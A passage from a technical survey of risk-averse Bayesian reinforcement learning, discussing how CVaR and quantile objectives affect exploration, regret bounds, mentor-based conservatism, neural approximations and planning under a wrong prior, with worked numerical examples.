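Few experiments on risk-averse Bayesian agents test any of this. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis conclude from their gridworld experiment that risk-averse policies explore less, but only their risk-seeking agents clearly differed from the risk-neutral ones. They describe the risk-seeking agents as over-exploring in one sense, which is a reason to expect risk-averse agents to explore less but doesn't demonstrate that they do. They measured lost reward and falls into the water, not how often an agent tried something unfamiliar.

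Their planner holds the posterior fixed, so even a clear drop in exploration would not have shown whether the agents judged the tests too risky or gave no value to learning. To separate these explanations, an experiment would need to run a Bayes-adaptive planner at several levels of risk aversion, on a task where learning requires giving up a definite amount of reward.

The original BR-MDP experiments had a Bayes-adaptive planner but no such price, since the gambler and the warehouse saw every outcome whatever they did.

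In the two-arm problem, suppose the agent observes in every round what the unknown arm would have paid, even when it doesn't pull that arm. With 1,000 rounds, $b=s=0.5$ and a tail fraction of 0.5, the agent pulls the safe arm once, sees the unknown arm's result and switches if that arm is good. It collects 749.75 on average and never less than 500. Without this observation, an agent with the same objective collects 500. Lin and colleagues' cautious gamblers that held back at first and bet later could also see results without betting. If they had needed to bet to see a result, they would have kept holding back.

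A shop that sells out sees only its sales, not the demand it couldn't meet. It can find out how high demand is only by ordering more than seems prudent. A cautious shop that never does this never collects the evidence that would justify larger orders.

### When refusal is the right choice

An agent that declines a test is not necessarily making a mistake. Suppose that pulling a bad arm causes damage of $L$ on top of the lost round. The break-even horizon becomes

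$$n=\frac{b\,(s+L)}{(\alpha-b)(1-s)} .$$

With $b=s=0.5$ and $L=10$, a risk-neutral agent needs at least 21 rounds for a test to be worthwhile, and an agent with a tail fraction of 0.6 needs at least 105. With fewer rounds, each agent's objective requires it to refuse the test. Song and colleagues give public health programmes and inventory systems as settings where data are scarce and trial and error is expensive.

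If a bad pull ends the episode with nothing, trying the arm returns either $n$ or 0. At a tail fraction of 0.6, its CVaR is $0.167n$, against $0.5n$ for the safe arm, so the agent should refuse to try it at every horizon. The fixed-posterior planner assigns the arm the same CVaR even when mistakes are harmless and easy to reverse. It treats every mistake as permanent, so its refusals are correct only when mistakes are permanent.

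An agent that gives up 250 to avoid losing half a unit is much harder to defend. CVaR at a tail fraction of 0.5 gives no weight to the better half of cases, however good they are and however little the agent would lose by finding out. Few people who choose this tail fraction can intend that, because they want to avoid bad outcomes, and 499.5 is hardly a bad outcome when the alternative is 500.

Whether an agent should refuse to explore depends largely on whose return the objective describes. A taxi that tries an unfamiliar road may delay its current passenger, while the benefit goes to later passengers. If the episode is one journey, $n$ is close to 1 and a cautious system should keep to the road it knows. If the episode is a year of service, the delay is trivial compared with the time later passengers could save, and a taxi that refuses to explore gives up that saving. The risk measure doesn't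 determine which episode length is right.

Philosophers disagree about whether avoiding free information is ever rational. Wakker regards it as a defect and hopes the result will count in favour of expected utility. In *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue that if the kind of risk avoidance defended by Lara Buchak is rational, then avoiding evidence can be commendable even by purely epistemic standards. Buchak's theory lets an agent give extra weight to worse outcomes according to their rank, as CVaR does. Bradley and Steele favour decision theories that permit but do not require an agent to avoid free evidence.

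The question is less pressing for a program than for a person. Someone who knows that bad news will make them timid may be unable to commit to a plan in advance, in which case avoiding the news can be sensible. A program that stores its original threshold can read the letter in the four-model problem and still gamble, so its designer has no reason to let it give up 2 units of reward to avoid reading the letter.

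## Keeping a cautious agent learning

A cautious agent that avoids an unfamiliar action learns nothing about it, so its reason for avoiding the action never goes away. Researchers have tried to prevent this by adding randomness to the agent's choices, giving it a bonus for unfamiliar actions, making it less cautious over time, or letting a mentor do the exploring. Most of these methods give up some of the protection the risk measure was meant to provide.

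### How quickly caution fades

The rate at which a BR-MDP's caution fades, one over the square root of the number of observations, comes from a limit theorem that Wang and Zhou prove in their 2025 paper. It covers a fixed policy, with CVaR as the risk measure and a posterior held fixed while planning. Let $V$ be the policy's true value in each state and $V^\rho$ its risk-averse value after $N$ observations. For large $N$,

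$$\sqrt N\,(I-\gamma P)(V^\rho-V)\ \Rightarrow\ \mathcal N\big(-\gamma k_\alpha\sigma,\ \gamma^2\,\mathrm{diag}(\sigma^2)\big),\qquad k_\alpha=\frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}.$$

The matrix $P$ contains the policy's true transition probabilities, and multiplying by $I-\gamma P$ isolates the error made in a single step. $\sigma^2(s)$ is the variance of the next state's value divided by the share of the data from state $s$, so rarely visited states have the largest deductions. The factor $k_\alpha$ is 0.8 at a tail fraction of 0.5 and 1.4 at 0.2.

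Suppose the next state's value has a standard deviation of 5 and the agent has visited the current state 100 times. If we ignore the discount, the one-step valuation at a tail fraction of 0.2 is too low by 0.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across data sets. The valuation is therefore still too high in about 8 per cent of data sets, compared with about 21 per cent at a tail fraction of 0.5.

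The result assumes that every state receives a fixed share of the data as $N$ grows. An agent that never tries an action doesn't meet this condition for that action, so the deduction stays the same.

### Exploring by random sampling

Wang and Zhou's algorithm gets new data by deliberately using a poor estimate of CVaR. In each episode, it draws $n$ models from the posterior, applies CVaR to those $n$ models alone, computes the best policy for the result and follows it for a fixed number of steps. Wang and Zhou set $n$ to $1/\alpha$, rounded up, where $\alpha$ is the tail fraction. If $1/\alpha$ is a whole number, the CVaR of the sample is its worst value. When $\alpha = 1$, the agent draws one model and acts as if it were true, which is the standard exploration method known as Thompson sampling or posterior sampling.

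In the two-arm problem from the previous section, with even odds that the unknown arm is good, an agent that computes CVaR exactly at a tail fraction of 0.5 or less never tries the arm. The sampling agent tries it as soon as all $n$ sampled models say that it is good. If the agent draws new models every round, the chances are:

| Tail fraction | Models drawn | Chance of a test per round | Average wait in rounds |
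|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1/4 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 1/32 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1,024 |
| 0.01 | 100 | about 10⁻³⁰ | about 10³⁰ |

The agent learns nothing while it delays the test, so the chance that the arm is bad is still one half when the agent finally pulls it. Here a lower tail fraction postpones the possible harm without making it less likely, unless the episode ends before the pull.

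Wang and Zhou also apply the method to contextual bandits, in which the agent sees some information, such as a patient's characteristics, before choosing each arm, and its choice doesn't affect later rounds. They measure performance with two versions of regret, the reward an agent loses by not choosing the best option. Conventional regret compares the chosen arm's expected reward with that of the truly best arm. Bayesian risk regret compares the chosen arm's CVaR under the current posterior with the highest CVaR available.

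Bayesian risk regret doesn't measure learning. An agent that always picks the arm with the highest CVaR has zero Bayesian risk regret, even if it pulls the safe arm forever when the unknown arm is better. In that case, its conventional regret grows by the same amount every round.

For both versions, Wang and Zhou prove bounds that grow with the square root of the number of rounds $T$, up to logarithmic factors. The bound on Bayesian risk regret is proportional to $1/\alpha$ for small tail fractions, but the bound on conventional regret is exponential in $1/\alpha$. With ten arms, three pieces of information per round and a tail fraction of 0.2, the conventional bound exceeds the largest regret possible with rewards between 0 and 1 until about $10^{26}$ rounds, so it is uninformative before then. The conventional bound also requires the algorithm to widen the posterior before sampling, and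 in a test of this size the algorithm did far worse with widening than without it.

In the same test, the best degree of caution depended on how many rounds the agent had. At tail fractions of 0.5 and 0.2, the agent had lower conventional regret than Thompson sampling. At 0.1, it had the lowest regret of all after about 50,000 rounds but the highest after 200,000.

Another test of the algorithm used Frozen Lake, a four-by-four grid with a goal and four holes, where the ice sometimes sends the agent sideways. An agent that falls into a hole escapes with a fixed probability at each attempt. When this escape probability was 0.1, the best of the four tail fractions tested was 0.01. The best fraction rose to 0.1 at an escape probability of 0.2, and to 0.2 at probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8. The agents with tail fractions of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 all had lower regret than Thompson sampling. Computation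 took 253 seconds at a tail fraction of 0.01, the most cautious setting, compared with 34 seconds at 0.1.

However, Frozen Lake is an easy test of exploration. The agent knew the map and had to learn only three distributions, for slipping, escaping and restarting after a goal. Each move on ordinary ice gave it information about slipping everywhere on the map, so it could learn most of what it needed without seeking out unfamiliar places.

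### A bonus for unfamiliar actions

Wang and Zhou could not prove a regret bound for this algorithm in a full MDP, because the nested risk measure defeats the usual techniques. They proved one for a variant that adds a bonus to each action's value:

$$\frac{3\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{|S|^2}{2(N_{s,a}+1)}\log\frac{4(n+1)|S|^2|A|\,T}{p}} .$$

Here $N_{s,a}$ is the number of times the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$, and $p$ is the allowed probability that the bound fails. Song and colleagues object that the bonus is largest early in learning, when data are scarce and caution matters most, so it can influence the agent's choices more than the risk measure does.

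The formula supports them. With 16 states, four actions, a discount factor of 0.8, a tail fraction of 0.2, a run of a million steps and $p=0.05$, the bonus for an untried action is about 700. With rewards of at most 1, no policy can be worth more than 5, but the bonus stays above 5 until the agent has tried that action nearly 20,000 times in the same state. The algorithm starts every value at 5 and only lowers it, so until then the action's value stays at 5, however much the risk measure deducts. A million steps are too few to try all 64 state-action pairs that often.

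Wang and Zhou took the idea for the variant from an earlier algorithm by Dong and colleagues, even though they had criticised that algorithm for compromising the robustness of its values with a bonus of this kind. They left the bonus out of their experiments, so the MDP bound doesn't apply to the Frozen Lake results.

### Moving from low quantiles to high ones

A quantile can either penalise or reward uncertainty, whereas CVaR can only penalise it, because CVaR is never above the mean. In the repeated bet, the 20 per cent quantile was lower after one win than after seven wins and three losses, which favours the familiar bet. The 90 per cent quantile is 0.95 after one win and 0.83 after seven wins and three losses, which favours the unfamiliar bet.

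Song and colleagues use this property to control exploration in a BR-MDP. For a quantile level $q$, they prove a limit theorem like the one for CVaR, with $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ in place of $-k_\alpha$. The average adjustment is −0.84 standard errors at $q=0.2$, zero at 0.5 and +1.28 at 0.9.

They also show when a nested value is a true lower bound. The nested CVaR in the example with the 80 per cent signal was not one. For a fixed policy and independent posteriors for each state, there is a posterior probability of at least $(1-q)^{|S|}$ that the policy's true value is no lower than the nested value at level $q$ in all $|S|$ states. With 16 states, a 90 per cent guarantee requires $q$ to be about 0.0066. The lowest level in their experiments was 0.1, which guarantees a probability of only about 19 per cent.

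Their algorithm chooses a separate level for every state and action:

$$q_k(s,a)=\max\Big\{1-\delta\,\frac{N_k(s,a)}{\bar N_k}\cdot\frac{\ln 2k}{\sqrt k},\ \ q_{\min}\Big\}.$$

$N_k(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$, with untried actions counted as one, and $\bar N_k$ is the average of these counts. $k$ is the number of plans the agent has made so far, and $\delta$ sets the strength of the caution. At first the counts are similar and the last factor is large, so every action gets the minimum level. Later the factor shrinks, and the level rises first for the actions the agent has tried least.

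In a problem with 16 states and four actions, with their settings of $\delta=10$, $q_{\min}=0.2$ and a discount factor of 0.8, an action the agent has never tried stays at a level of 0.2 for roughly 440 steps. It passes 0.5 after about 630 steps and 0.9 after about 2,100. An action with the average number of tries is still at 0.2 when the run ends after 4,500 steps. The agent therefore remains cautious about actions it knows while becoming optimistic about the ones it has avoided.

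The agent makes a new plan at random intervals, which Song and colleagues call pseudo-episodes. After each step, it keeps its plan with probability $\gamma$. Otherwise, it updates the posterior and the levels, then plans again. At $\gamma=0.8$, a plan lasts five steps on average. A plan lasts at least $i$ further steps with probability $\gamma^i$, so its expected total reward matches the discounted reward that the agent maximises. The agent still holds the posterior fixed while planning, so it leaves out the value of information and uses the high quantile as a substitute.

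Averaged over environments drawn from the prior, the regret relative to the true optimum is at most of the order

$$\frac{\gamma\sqrt{|S||A|T}}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{\delta\,|S||A|\sqrt T}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3},$$

apart from logarithms. Song and colleagues prove a similar bound relative to the best value of a BR-MDP that uses $q_{\min}$ everywhere. By contrast, they show that an agent with a permanently low level can fall into what they call a self-confirming trap, where it never tests the better option and its regret grows in proportion to $T$.

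The second term of the bound comes from the agent's early caution. With $\delta=10$ and 64 combinations of state and action, it is 100 times the first. Song and colleagues point out that $\delta=1/\sqrt{|S||A|}$ would match the rate of the best Bayesian algorithms. Here $\delta$ would be 0.125, and an action with the average number of tries would never have a level below 0.87. The agent would be optimistic from the first step, so the setting with the best guarantee removes the caution the schedule was designed to provide.

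The proof also requires the agent's values to be optimistic with high probability. At $\delta=10$, the proof's lower bound on that probability is above zero only after about 157 million plans, but a 4,500-step experiment contains about 900. The experiments are therefore the only evidence about these settings.

Song and colleagues ran 100 repetitions of two kinds of task. One of them, RiverSwim, is a chain of 6 or 10 states with a reward of 0.005 near the start and a much larger one at the far end. In the longer chain, agents with fixed risk levels of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 stayed near the start, and their regret grew almost linearly. A level of 0.5 is roughly risk-neutral, so risk aversion can't fully explain this. A planner that ignores what it might learn also has little reason to go that far. The agent with the schedule reached the far end earlier than posterior sampling and had lower regret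 in both chains.

The other task is a Frozen Lake with a shortcut that leads to a hole with probability 0.7 or 0.9. Posterior sampling had higher regret than all the quantile agents, because it sometimes drew a model in which the shortcut looked safe. Among the fixed quantile levels, 0.3 generally did better than 0.5, while 0.1 was sometimes worse than 0.3. Song and colleagues claim an advantage for their schedule over posterior sampling, but not over the best fixed level.

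They also report that the agent with the schedule generally had the highest value at the 10 per cent quantile of its own posterior, which they interpret as robustness. But the agents have different posteriors. An agent that has collected more useful data has a narrower posterior, which raises its 10 per cent quantile even if its policy is no more cautious.

On the lake without the shortcut, raising $\delta$ from 5 to 15 lowered the total regret slightly, from 297 to 288, even though the bound rises with $\delta$.

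### Seeking epistemic risk

If caution about models suppresses exploration, the opposite attitude should encourage it. O'Donoghue (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, builds an exploration method called K-learning on this idea. It uses the entropic measure with the sign of $\beta$ reversed. With $\tau = 1/|\beta|$, an uncertain amount $X$ is worth as much to the agent as a guaranteed

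$$\tau\log\mathbb E\big[e^{X/\tau}\big].$$

If $X$ is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, this equals $\mu+\sigma^2/(2\tau)$. The second term is a bonus that grows with uncertainty. A single pull of the unknown arm is worth 0.83 at $\tau=0.25$ but 0.17 to a cautious agent with $\beta=4$, while the safe arm is worth 0.5 in both cases.

O'Donoghue chose the exponential because, apart from its linear special case, it is the only utility function for which the value of a sum of independent amounts equals the sum of their values. A Bellman equation requires this property to split a return into the next reward and the rest. K-learning adds a bonus for epistemic uncertainty to every reward, solves the resulting equation for the values $K(s,a)$, and picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{K(s,a)/\tau}$. Its regret over $T$ steps is of order $L^{3/2}\sqrt{|S||A|T}$,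 where $L$ is the length of an episode. This is within a factor of $L$ of the lower bound, although the two bounds rest on different assumptions.

Under the paper's formula, the value approaches the mean as $\tau$ grows and the best case as $\tau$ approaches 0 from above. The agent is therefore risk-neutral in the limit of large $\tau$, although the paper describes it as risk-neutral in the limit where $\tau$ goes to 0.

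O'Donoghue (2023), in *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization*, turns the choice of $\tau$ into a game. One player picks the policy that maximises the optimistic value, and the other picks the $\tau$ that minimises it. This value includes the uncertainty bonuses and also $\tau$ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how randomly it acts. With two equally promising arms, the optimistic value is

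$$\mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{2\tau}+\tau\log 2 .$$

A small $\tau$ makes the bonus too large, and a large $\tau$ makes the entropy term too large. The minimum is at $\tau\approx 0.85\sigma$. As data reduce $\sigma$, $\tau$ also falls, the bonus shrinks, and the agent chooses the better arm more consistently, so the designer doesn't need to set a schedule for $\tau$.

These agents, however, have no protection against bad models. If a bad arm gave a reward of −10 instead of 0, the exponential formula would still assign the pull a value of 0.83 when $\tau=0.25$, because the good case dominates the average. An agent maximising that value would try an arm with an even chance of doing serious damage.

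### What regret bounds leave out

A sublinear regret bound means average regret per step tends to zero. An agent that suffers a disaster of any fixed size at the start still satisfies this condition if it acts perfectly afterwards.

The definition of regret in an MDP makes the problem worse. Wang and Zhou, like Song and colleagues, add up the difference between the best possible value and the policy's value at the states the agent actually visits. Once the agent enters a bad state it can't leave, even the best policy could do no better from there, so the agent's regret stops growing.

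An example from Song and colleagues, here with invented numbers, shows the effect. A safe action gives a reward of 0.3 and can be repeated forever. A risky action gives no reward at first, then either 1 on every later step (with probability 0.8) or −1 on every later step (with probability 0.2). The discount factor is 0.9. A risk-neutral agent takes the risky action, and an agent that uses a quantile level of 0.2 or less takes the safe one.

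| Agent | Model | Later reward per step | Regret over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | Good | 1 | 0 |
| Risk-neutral | Bad | −1 | 12 |
| Cautious | Good | 0.3 | 600 |
| Cautious | Bad | 0.3 | 0 |

If the risk-neutral agent ends up in the bad state, it loses 1 at every step from then on, but its regret stays at 12 from the first step onward. The cautious agent's regret in the good model grows by 6 at every step. Weighted by the probabilities, total regret after 100 steps is 2.4 for the risk-neutral agent and 480 for the cautious one. Anyone who judged the agents by total regret would conclude that caution was a serious mistake, however much they wanted to avoid a one-in-five chance of permanent loss.

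O'Donoghue's agents start again in every episode, so no mistake can last beyond the episode in which it occurs. The bounds are easier to interpret in this setting, but the setting excludes permanent harm.

### The risk of regret and the risk of a bad return

Averaging regret over models also hides the models in which an agent does worst. One response is to apply CVaR to the regret, averaging the highest regrets instead of the lowest returns. CVaR of regret and CVaR of return can rank the same options differently.

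In the last example, with risk measured once from the starting state, the risky action has a regret of 12 with probability 0.2 and the safe action has a regret of 6 with probability 0.8. At a tail fraction of 0.5, the CVaR of regret is 4.8 for the risky action and 6 for the safe one, so an agent that minimises it takes the risky action. An agent that maximises the CVaR of the discounted return takes the safe action, because that CVaR is 3 for the safe action and 1.8 for the risky one. The two agents choose different actions at all tail fractions between 0.4 and 0.6.

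Minimising the CVaR of regret also reverses the refusal that was hardest to defend, which was leaving the unknown arm untried with 1,000 rounds left. Never trying the arm gives a regret of 500 if it is good, while trying it gives a regret of 0.5 if it is bad. At a tail fraction of 0.5, the agent therefore tries the arm, because a missed gain counts as a loss.

For the same reason, an agent that minimises the CVaR of its regret can accept a serious risk of ruin. Suppose that the safe arm pays 0.4 per round, for a total of 400, and that pulling a bad arm ends the episode with nothing. Trying the unknown arm has a regret of 400 if it is bad, and refusing has a regret of 600 if it is good. With even odds and a tail fraction of 0.5, the agent tries the arm, accepting an even chance of ending with nothing when it could have had a certain 400. Assuming the worst prior for each option gives the same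 two regrets, so pessimism about the prior doesn't change the choice. An agent that maximises the CVaR of its return chooses the safe arm.

### Leaving the exploring to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, keep the agent pessimistic and get the missing data from a mentor, who may be a person or an existing policy known to be safe. The agent collects its most probable models until their total posterior probability reaches a chosen level. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward under the worst model in that set. A higher level admits more models and makes the agent more pessimistic. At any step, the agent can let the mentor choose the action instead.

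"Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism" proves that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, while the probability of deferring to the mentor falls to zero. It also proves that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, never itself cause a kind of event that has not happened before. Unlike a regret bound, this second result directly addresses permanent harm.

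Both results assume that the true environment is among the agent's models. The second also requires the agent to have models in which unprecedented events have terrible consequences, so that it always has a reason to avoid such events. The agent is idealised and has unlimited computing power.

In the two-arm problem, such an agent would keep both models in its set and never pull the unknown arm. If the mentor pulled it once and it was good, the agent could use it from then on. If the mentor always chose the safe arm, the agent would too, and the guarantee would still hold because it requires only that the agent do as well as the mentor. A mentor who pulls the arm blindly takes the same risk the agent would have taken, so deferring makes the test safer only if the mentor knows something about the arm that the agent doesn't.

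## Neural approximations and the effect of a wrong prior

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent has unlimited computing power, but a real agent has to approximate its posterior, its plan or both. Rigter classes his Bayes-adaptive CVaR algorithm, RA-BAMCP, as a tabular method, which suits small sets of discrete states and actions, and notes that it needs a suitable prior. The posterior alone soon becomes too large for a table as the number of models increases. Rounding its probabilities to steps of 0.1, as Lin and colleagues did for their "exact" calculations, leaves 3,003 possible beliefs over six models and about 20 million over 20. A robot that observes camera images has no table of counts to update.

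### A network in place of the posterior

A recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from one step to the next, can replace both the posterior and the plan. For each training episode, the program samples a model, resets the memory and runs the network in that model, without including the model's identity in the network's input. The program then adjusts the weights to raise the return.

In *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022) explain why the best network under this training acts like a Bayesian. Its actions can depend only on the history. Among training episodes that share a history, the models occur in proportion to their posterior probabilities. The action with the best average result over those episodes is therefore also the best one under the posterior.

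If the win probabilities in the two-round bet are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, for example, the best network would play exactly like the Bayes-adaptive agent, though it might never compute a Beta distribution. But the argument covers only the best network, and training may not find it. The designer also still chooses a prior by choosing the training distribution.

### Making the training environment unlucky

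Ordinary training produces a risk-neutral agent. Grau-Moya and colleagues made agents cautious by changing the environment they trained in. At each step, the program draws several possible next states from the sampled model and favours those to which the agent currently assigns a low value. With many draws, the next state follows

$$\rho(s'|s,a)\ \propto\ T(s'|s,a)\,e^{-\beta V(s')} ,$$

where positive $\beta$ means caution (the paper uses the opposite sign). They had first tried taking the more extreme of just two draws, which had too strong an effect.

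They show that the agent's value for an action is then roughly the mean minus $\beta$ times the variance. For small $\beta$, this deducts twice as much for variance as the entropic measure does. For larger $\beta$, the agent's value can violate monotonicity, which the entropic measure always satisfies. At $\beta=1$, an even chance of −1 or 0 has a value of −0.73, while an even chance of −1 or 1 has a value of −0.76, although the second gamble is never worse.

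In the experiments, agents chose between two urns of ten marbles. Green marbles gave a reward of 1, red marbles −1 and white marbles 0. During testing, one urn was all white and the other held one of the 66 possible mixtures. In the first experiment, the agents saw the contents and chose once. A risk-neutral agent takes the mixed urn in the 30 cases where greens outnumber reds. By the formula above, an agent with $\beta=1$ should take it only when greens outnumber reds by more than 7.4 to 1, which happens in 12 cases. The trained agents mostly chose the white urn at $\beta=1$, and they took the mixed urn more often as $\beta$ moved towards risk-seeking values.

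In the second experiment, the agents saw only the marbles they drew, over 20 rounds. The cautious agents again preferred the white urn, but enough draws should remove this risk aversion if the reweighting depends only on colour. At $\beta=1$, an urn with equal numbers of reds and greens gives 88 per cent reds during training. An agent that later draws equal numbers of each will infer that the urn resembles those that gave even draws in training, which held about nine greens and one red. It will expect the even draws to continue and value the urn close to its true mean of 0. The caution in this experiment probably came from low initial expectations, which kept the agents from drawing many marbles from the mixed urn.

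The reweighting also does not affect epistemic uncertainty, because it changes the chance events within a sampled model but not how often the program samples each model. In the earlier example, option M pays 10 or 0 depending on the model, and option C pays 10 or 0 depending on a coin toss. Training with this reweighting applies a form of the aleatoric objective at every step, so it would lower the value of C and leave M at 5.

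### Telling risk from ambiguity

Grau-Moya and colleagues used a second procedure to produce caution about the unknown. They trained 20 recurrent networks on urns with red, green and white marbles. After training, the networks' value estimates agreed for familiar colours but differed for colours they had never seen. Another network then learned to choose between urns using the average and spread of the 20 estimates, without access to the marbles themselves. Its training urns also contained blue marbles, which were new to the 20 networks and gave a reward of −1, 0, 1 or 2, depending on the experiment.

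The test used yellow marbles, which no network had seen. As the number of yellow marbles in an urn rose, the 20 networks disagreed more, agents trained with bad blue marbles avoided the urn more often, and agents trained with good blue marbles chose it more often. The same thing happened in a gridworld where agents had 80 steps to collect marbles. Agents that had had bad experience of an unfamiliar colour picked up fewer marbles of a new colour. They also picked up slightly fewer of the green marbles they wanted, because they had more marbles to steer around.

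Choices with known odds separate the two attitudes. The table gives the preferences that Grau-Moya and colleagues derive for three kinds of agent.

| Second box compared with the first | Maximises the mean, with a prior | Risk-averse, with a prior | Ambiguity-averse only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher mean, same variance | Second | Second | Second |
| Same mean, higher variance | Indifferent | First | Indifferent |
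| Unknown payoffs | Indifferent | First | First |

The results are weaker evidence than they appear that the trained agents fit the last column. An agent that has lost 1 on every unfamiliar marble so far has good reason to expect the next unfamiliar colour to be bad, and an ordinary mean-maximiser with that expectation would also avoid yellow. Swapping the colours' payoffs would distinguish such a mean-maximiser from an agent that fits the column, as Grau-Moya and colleagues note in discussing Ellsberg's choices, but none of their five experiments includes a swap.

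### Training on the hardest models

It is hard to find work from 2025 or 2026 that trains a belief-conditioned network with an explicit risk measure over its posterior. The 2025 review *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making* restates the CVaR game of Rigter and colleagues and calls computing CVaR intractable. The closest recent methods change how often an adaptive agent encounters each model, as epistemic caution requires.

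In *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026) study agents that must adapt to a new task in a few trials or none. Their method draws a large pool of tasks, predicts the agent's loss on each, and trains the agent on the tasks with the highest predicted losses. If it keeps the hardest quarter and the predictions are right, the training objective approximates CVaR over tasks at a tail fraction of 0.25. If each task is a model and the loss is the negative expected return, this CVaR is the epistemic objective. *Fast and Robust* (2025) also uses CVaR over a distribution of tasks.

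The predictions save simulation time but lag behind the agent. A predictor is fitted to results from before the agent's latest update, and that update can change which tasks are hardest. Wen and colleagues bound the resulting error by a term proportional to the learning rate. Their own predictor forecasts the next losses from the latest batch, and if it captures how the losses are changing, the remaining lag error is proportional to the square of the learning rate. They report better tail results than earlier predictors gave.

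### One risk measure over learned models

In *One Risk to Rule Them All*, Rigter and colleagues use a reweighting much like that of Grau-Moya and colleagues, but their algorithm, 1R2R, draws the possible next states from its whole ensemble of neural networks. With CVaR, it repeats these steps:

1. Start from a state in the dataset and let the current policy choose an action.
2. Draw a set of possible next states from the ensemble.
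3. Rank them by estimated value, keep the worst fraction $\alpha$ and move to one of these at random.
4. Store the transition, continue for a few steps, and update the policy and values on a mixture of real and simulated data.

The posterior stays fixed, so the finished policy does not adapt to what it observes in use.

The table gives CVaR at a tail fraction of 0.1, and higher values are better. The two robot tasks add strong random forces to simulated walking or hopping.

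| Task | 1R2R with CVaR | Best earlier risk-averse method | Best risk-neutral method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 64.0 | 67.6 | 55.0 |
| HIV treatment | 53.9 | 26.7 | 52.5 |
| Hopper, data from a learning agent | 51.4 | 38.9 | 50.9 |
| Walker, data from mediocre and expert policies | 10.8 | 26.7 | 60.2 |

1R2R clearly beat the earlier risk-averse methods on HIV treatment, but a risk-neutral method came within two points of it. 1R2R did badly on the mixed walker data, and Rigter and colleagues say it may be less suited to such mixtures. All the competing methods date from 2022 or earlier, so the scores do not show how 1R2R compares with current methods.

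They also acknowledge that each network predicts a normal distribution, which cannot represent two separate outcomes. Suppose the next state is worth 10 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise. With enough data, every network learns the same normal distribution, with mean 9.5 and standard deviation 2.2. Its CVaR at a tail fraction of 0.05 is 5, whereas the true CVaR is 0. Because the networks all make the same prediction, measuring their disagreement does not reveal this error.

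### A prior with the wrong weights

The experiments on Bayes-adaptive agents did little to test the effect of a wrong prior. Rigter and colleagues drew RA-BAMCP's test environments from the agent's own prior, so the prior was correct. Lin and colleagues fixed the true win probability in their betting game, but both values they used were among the six candidate values in the agent's prior.

In *Robust and Adaptive Planning under Model Uncertainty*, Sharma, Harrison and colleagues (2019) address incorrect priors by applying a coherent risk measure to the expected returns across a finite set of models. In dual form, this is a game in which an adversary reweights the prior once, before the episode, and the agent then learns and acts as usual. The agent never observes the adversary's choice, so the error that Hau and colleagues found in the CVaR recursion does not arise.

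RAMCP grows one search tree for all the models. In each round it simulates every model, weights the results by the adversary's current prior and improves the agent's plan. It then solves a linear program to find the reweighting that is worst for the agent. The adversary's best response can jump from one model to another, so both sides play the average of their past choices. One version provably converges to an optimal policy, and a faster version without such a proof gave similar results.

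The first test is a bandit with four arms, two pulls and two possible models, which have prior probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Pulling arm 1 or arm 2 reveals which model is true, after which the best remaining arm gives an average reward of 0.6. Arm 1 gives a small negative reward under either model, while arm 2 gives 0.5 under model 1 and -0.5 under model 2. The values below follow from the paper's list of rewards.

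| First pull | Return, model 1 | Return, model 2 | Mean | CVaR at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm 2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.1 |
| Arm 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.5 |
| Arm 1 with probability 10/11, else arm 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

The cautious agent scores 0.15 lower on average under the stated prior, but its result does not depend on the prior. It does better than the other agent if the true probability of model 2 is above about 0.55 instead of 0.4. Both agents explore on the first pull, and caution changes only which test they choose.

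The second test is a simulated patient whose health runs from 0 (death) to 19 and starts at 3. There are three treatments and 15 possible response profiles, one with a prior probability of 0.25 and the others with 0.0536 each. Sharma and colleagues ran the planner 500 times at each of three tail fractions. The risk-neutral plan did best when the prior was right, but its results fell quickly as the true distribution shifted towards the worse profiles. A tail fraction of 0.2 made the results much steadier but lowered the average, while 0.6 gave some of that steadiness with little loss in the average.

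They also report that exponential weighting did worse under every distribution they tried. But they applied the exponential to individual rewards, and the sum of those exponentials differs from the exponential of the return, so the comparison gives little evidence about the entropic measure of the return.

At a tail fraction of 0.2, the adversary can raise the probability of a rare profile from 5 to 27 per cent. But each patient has only one profile, and planning as if it were certainly a particular rare one would require a tail fraction of 0.0536 or less. If the prior gives a profile zero probability, no tail fraction is small enough, because any multiple of zero is zero.

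### When the true model is missing

The earlier bet pays 15 for a win and costs 18 for a loss. In this version, the gambler considers only two win probabilities, 0.2 and 0.7, and thinks them equally likely. The true probability is 0.5, so each bet loses 1.5 on average. The gambler sees every result, even after passing.

One win and one loss together have probability $0.7\times0.3=0.21$ under one model and $0.2\times0.8=0.16$ under the other. Each such pair therefore multiplies the odds in favour of 0.7 by 1.31. With equal numbers of wins and losses, the gambler's beliefs develop as follows:

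| Results seen | Posterior probability of 0.2 | Posterior mean of the next bet | Epistemic CVaR at 0.2 | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −3.2 | −11.4 | −1.5 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 1.7 | −11.4 | −1.5 |
| 30 | 0.017 | 4.8 | 3.7 | −1.5 |
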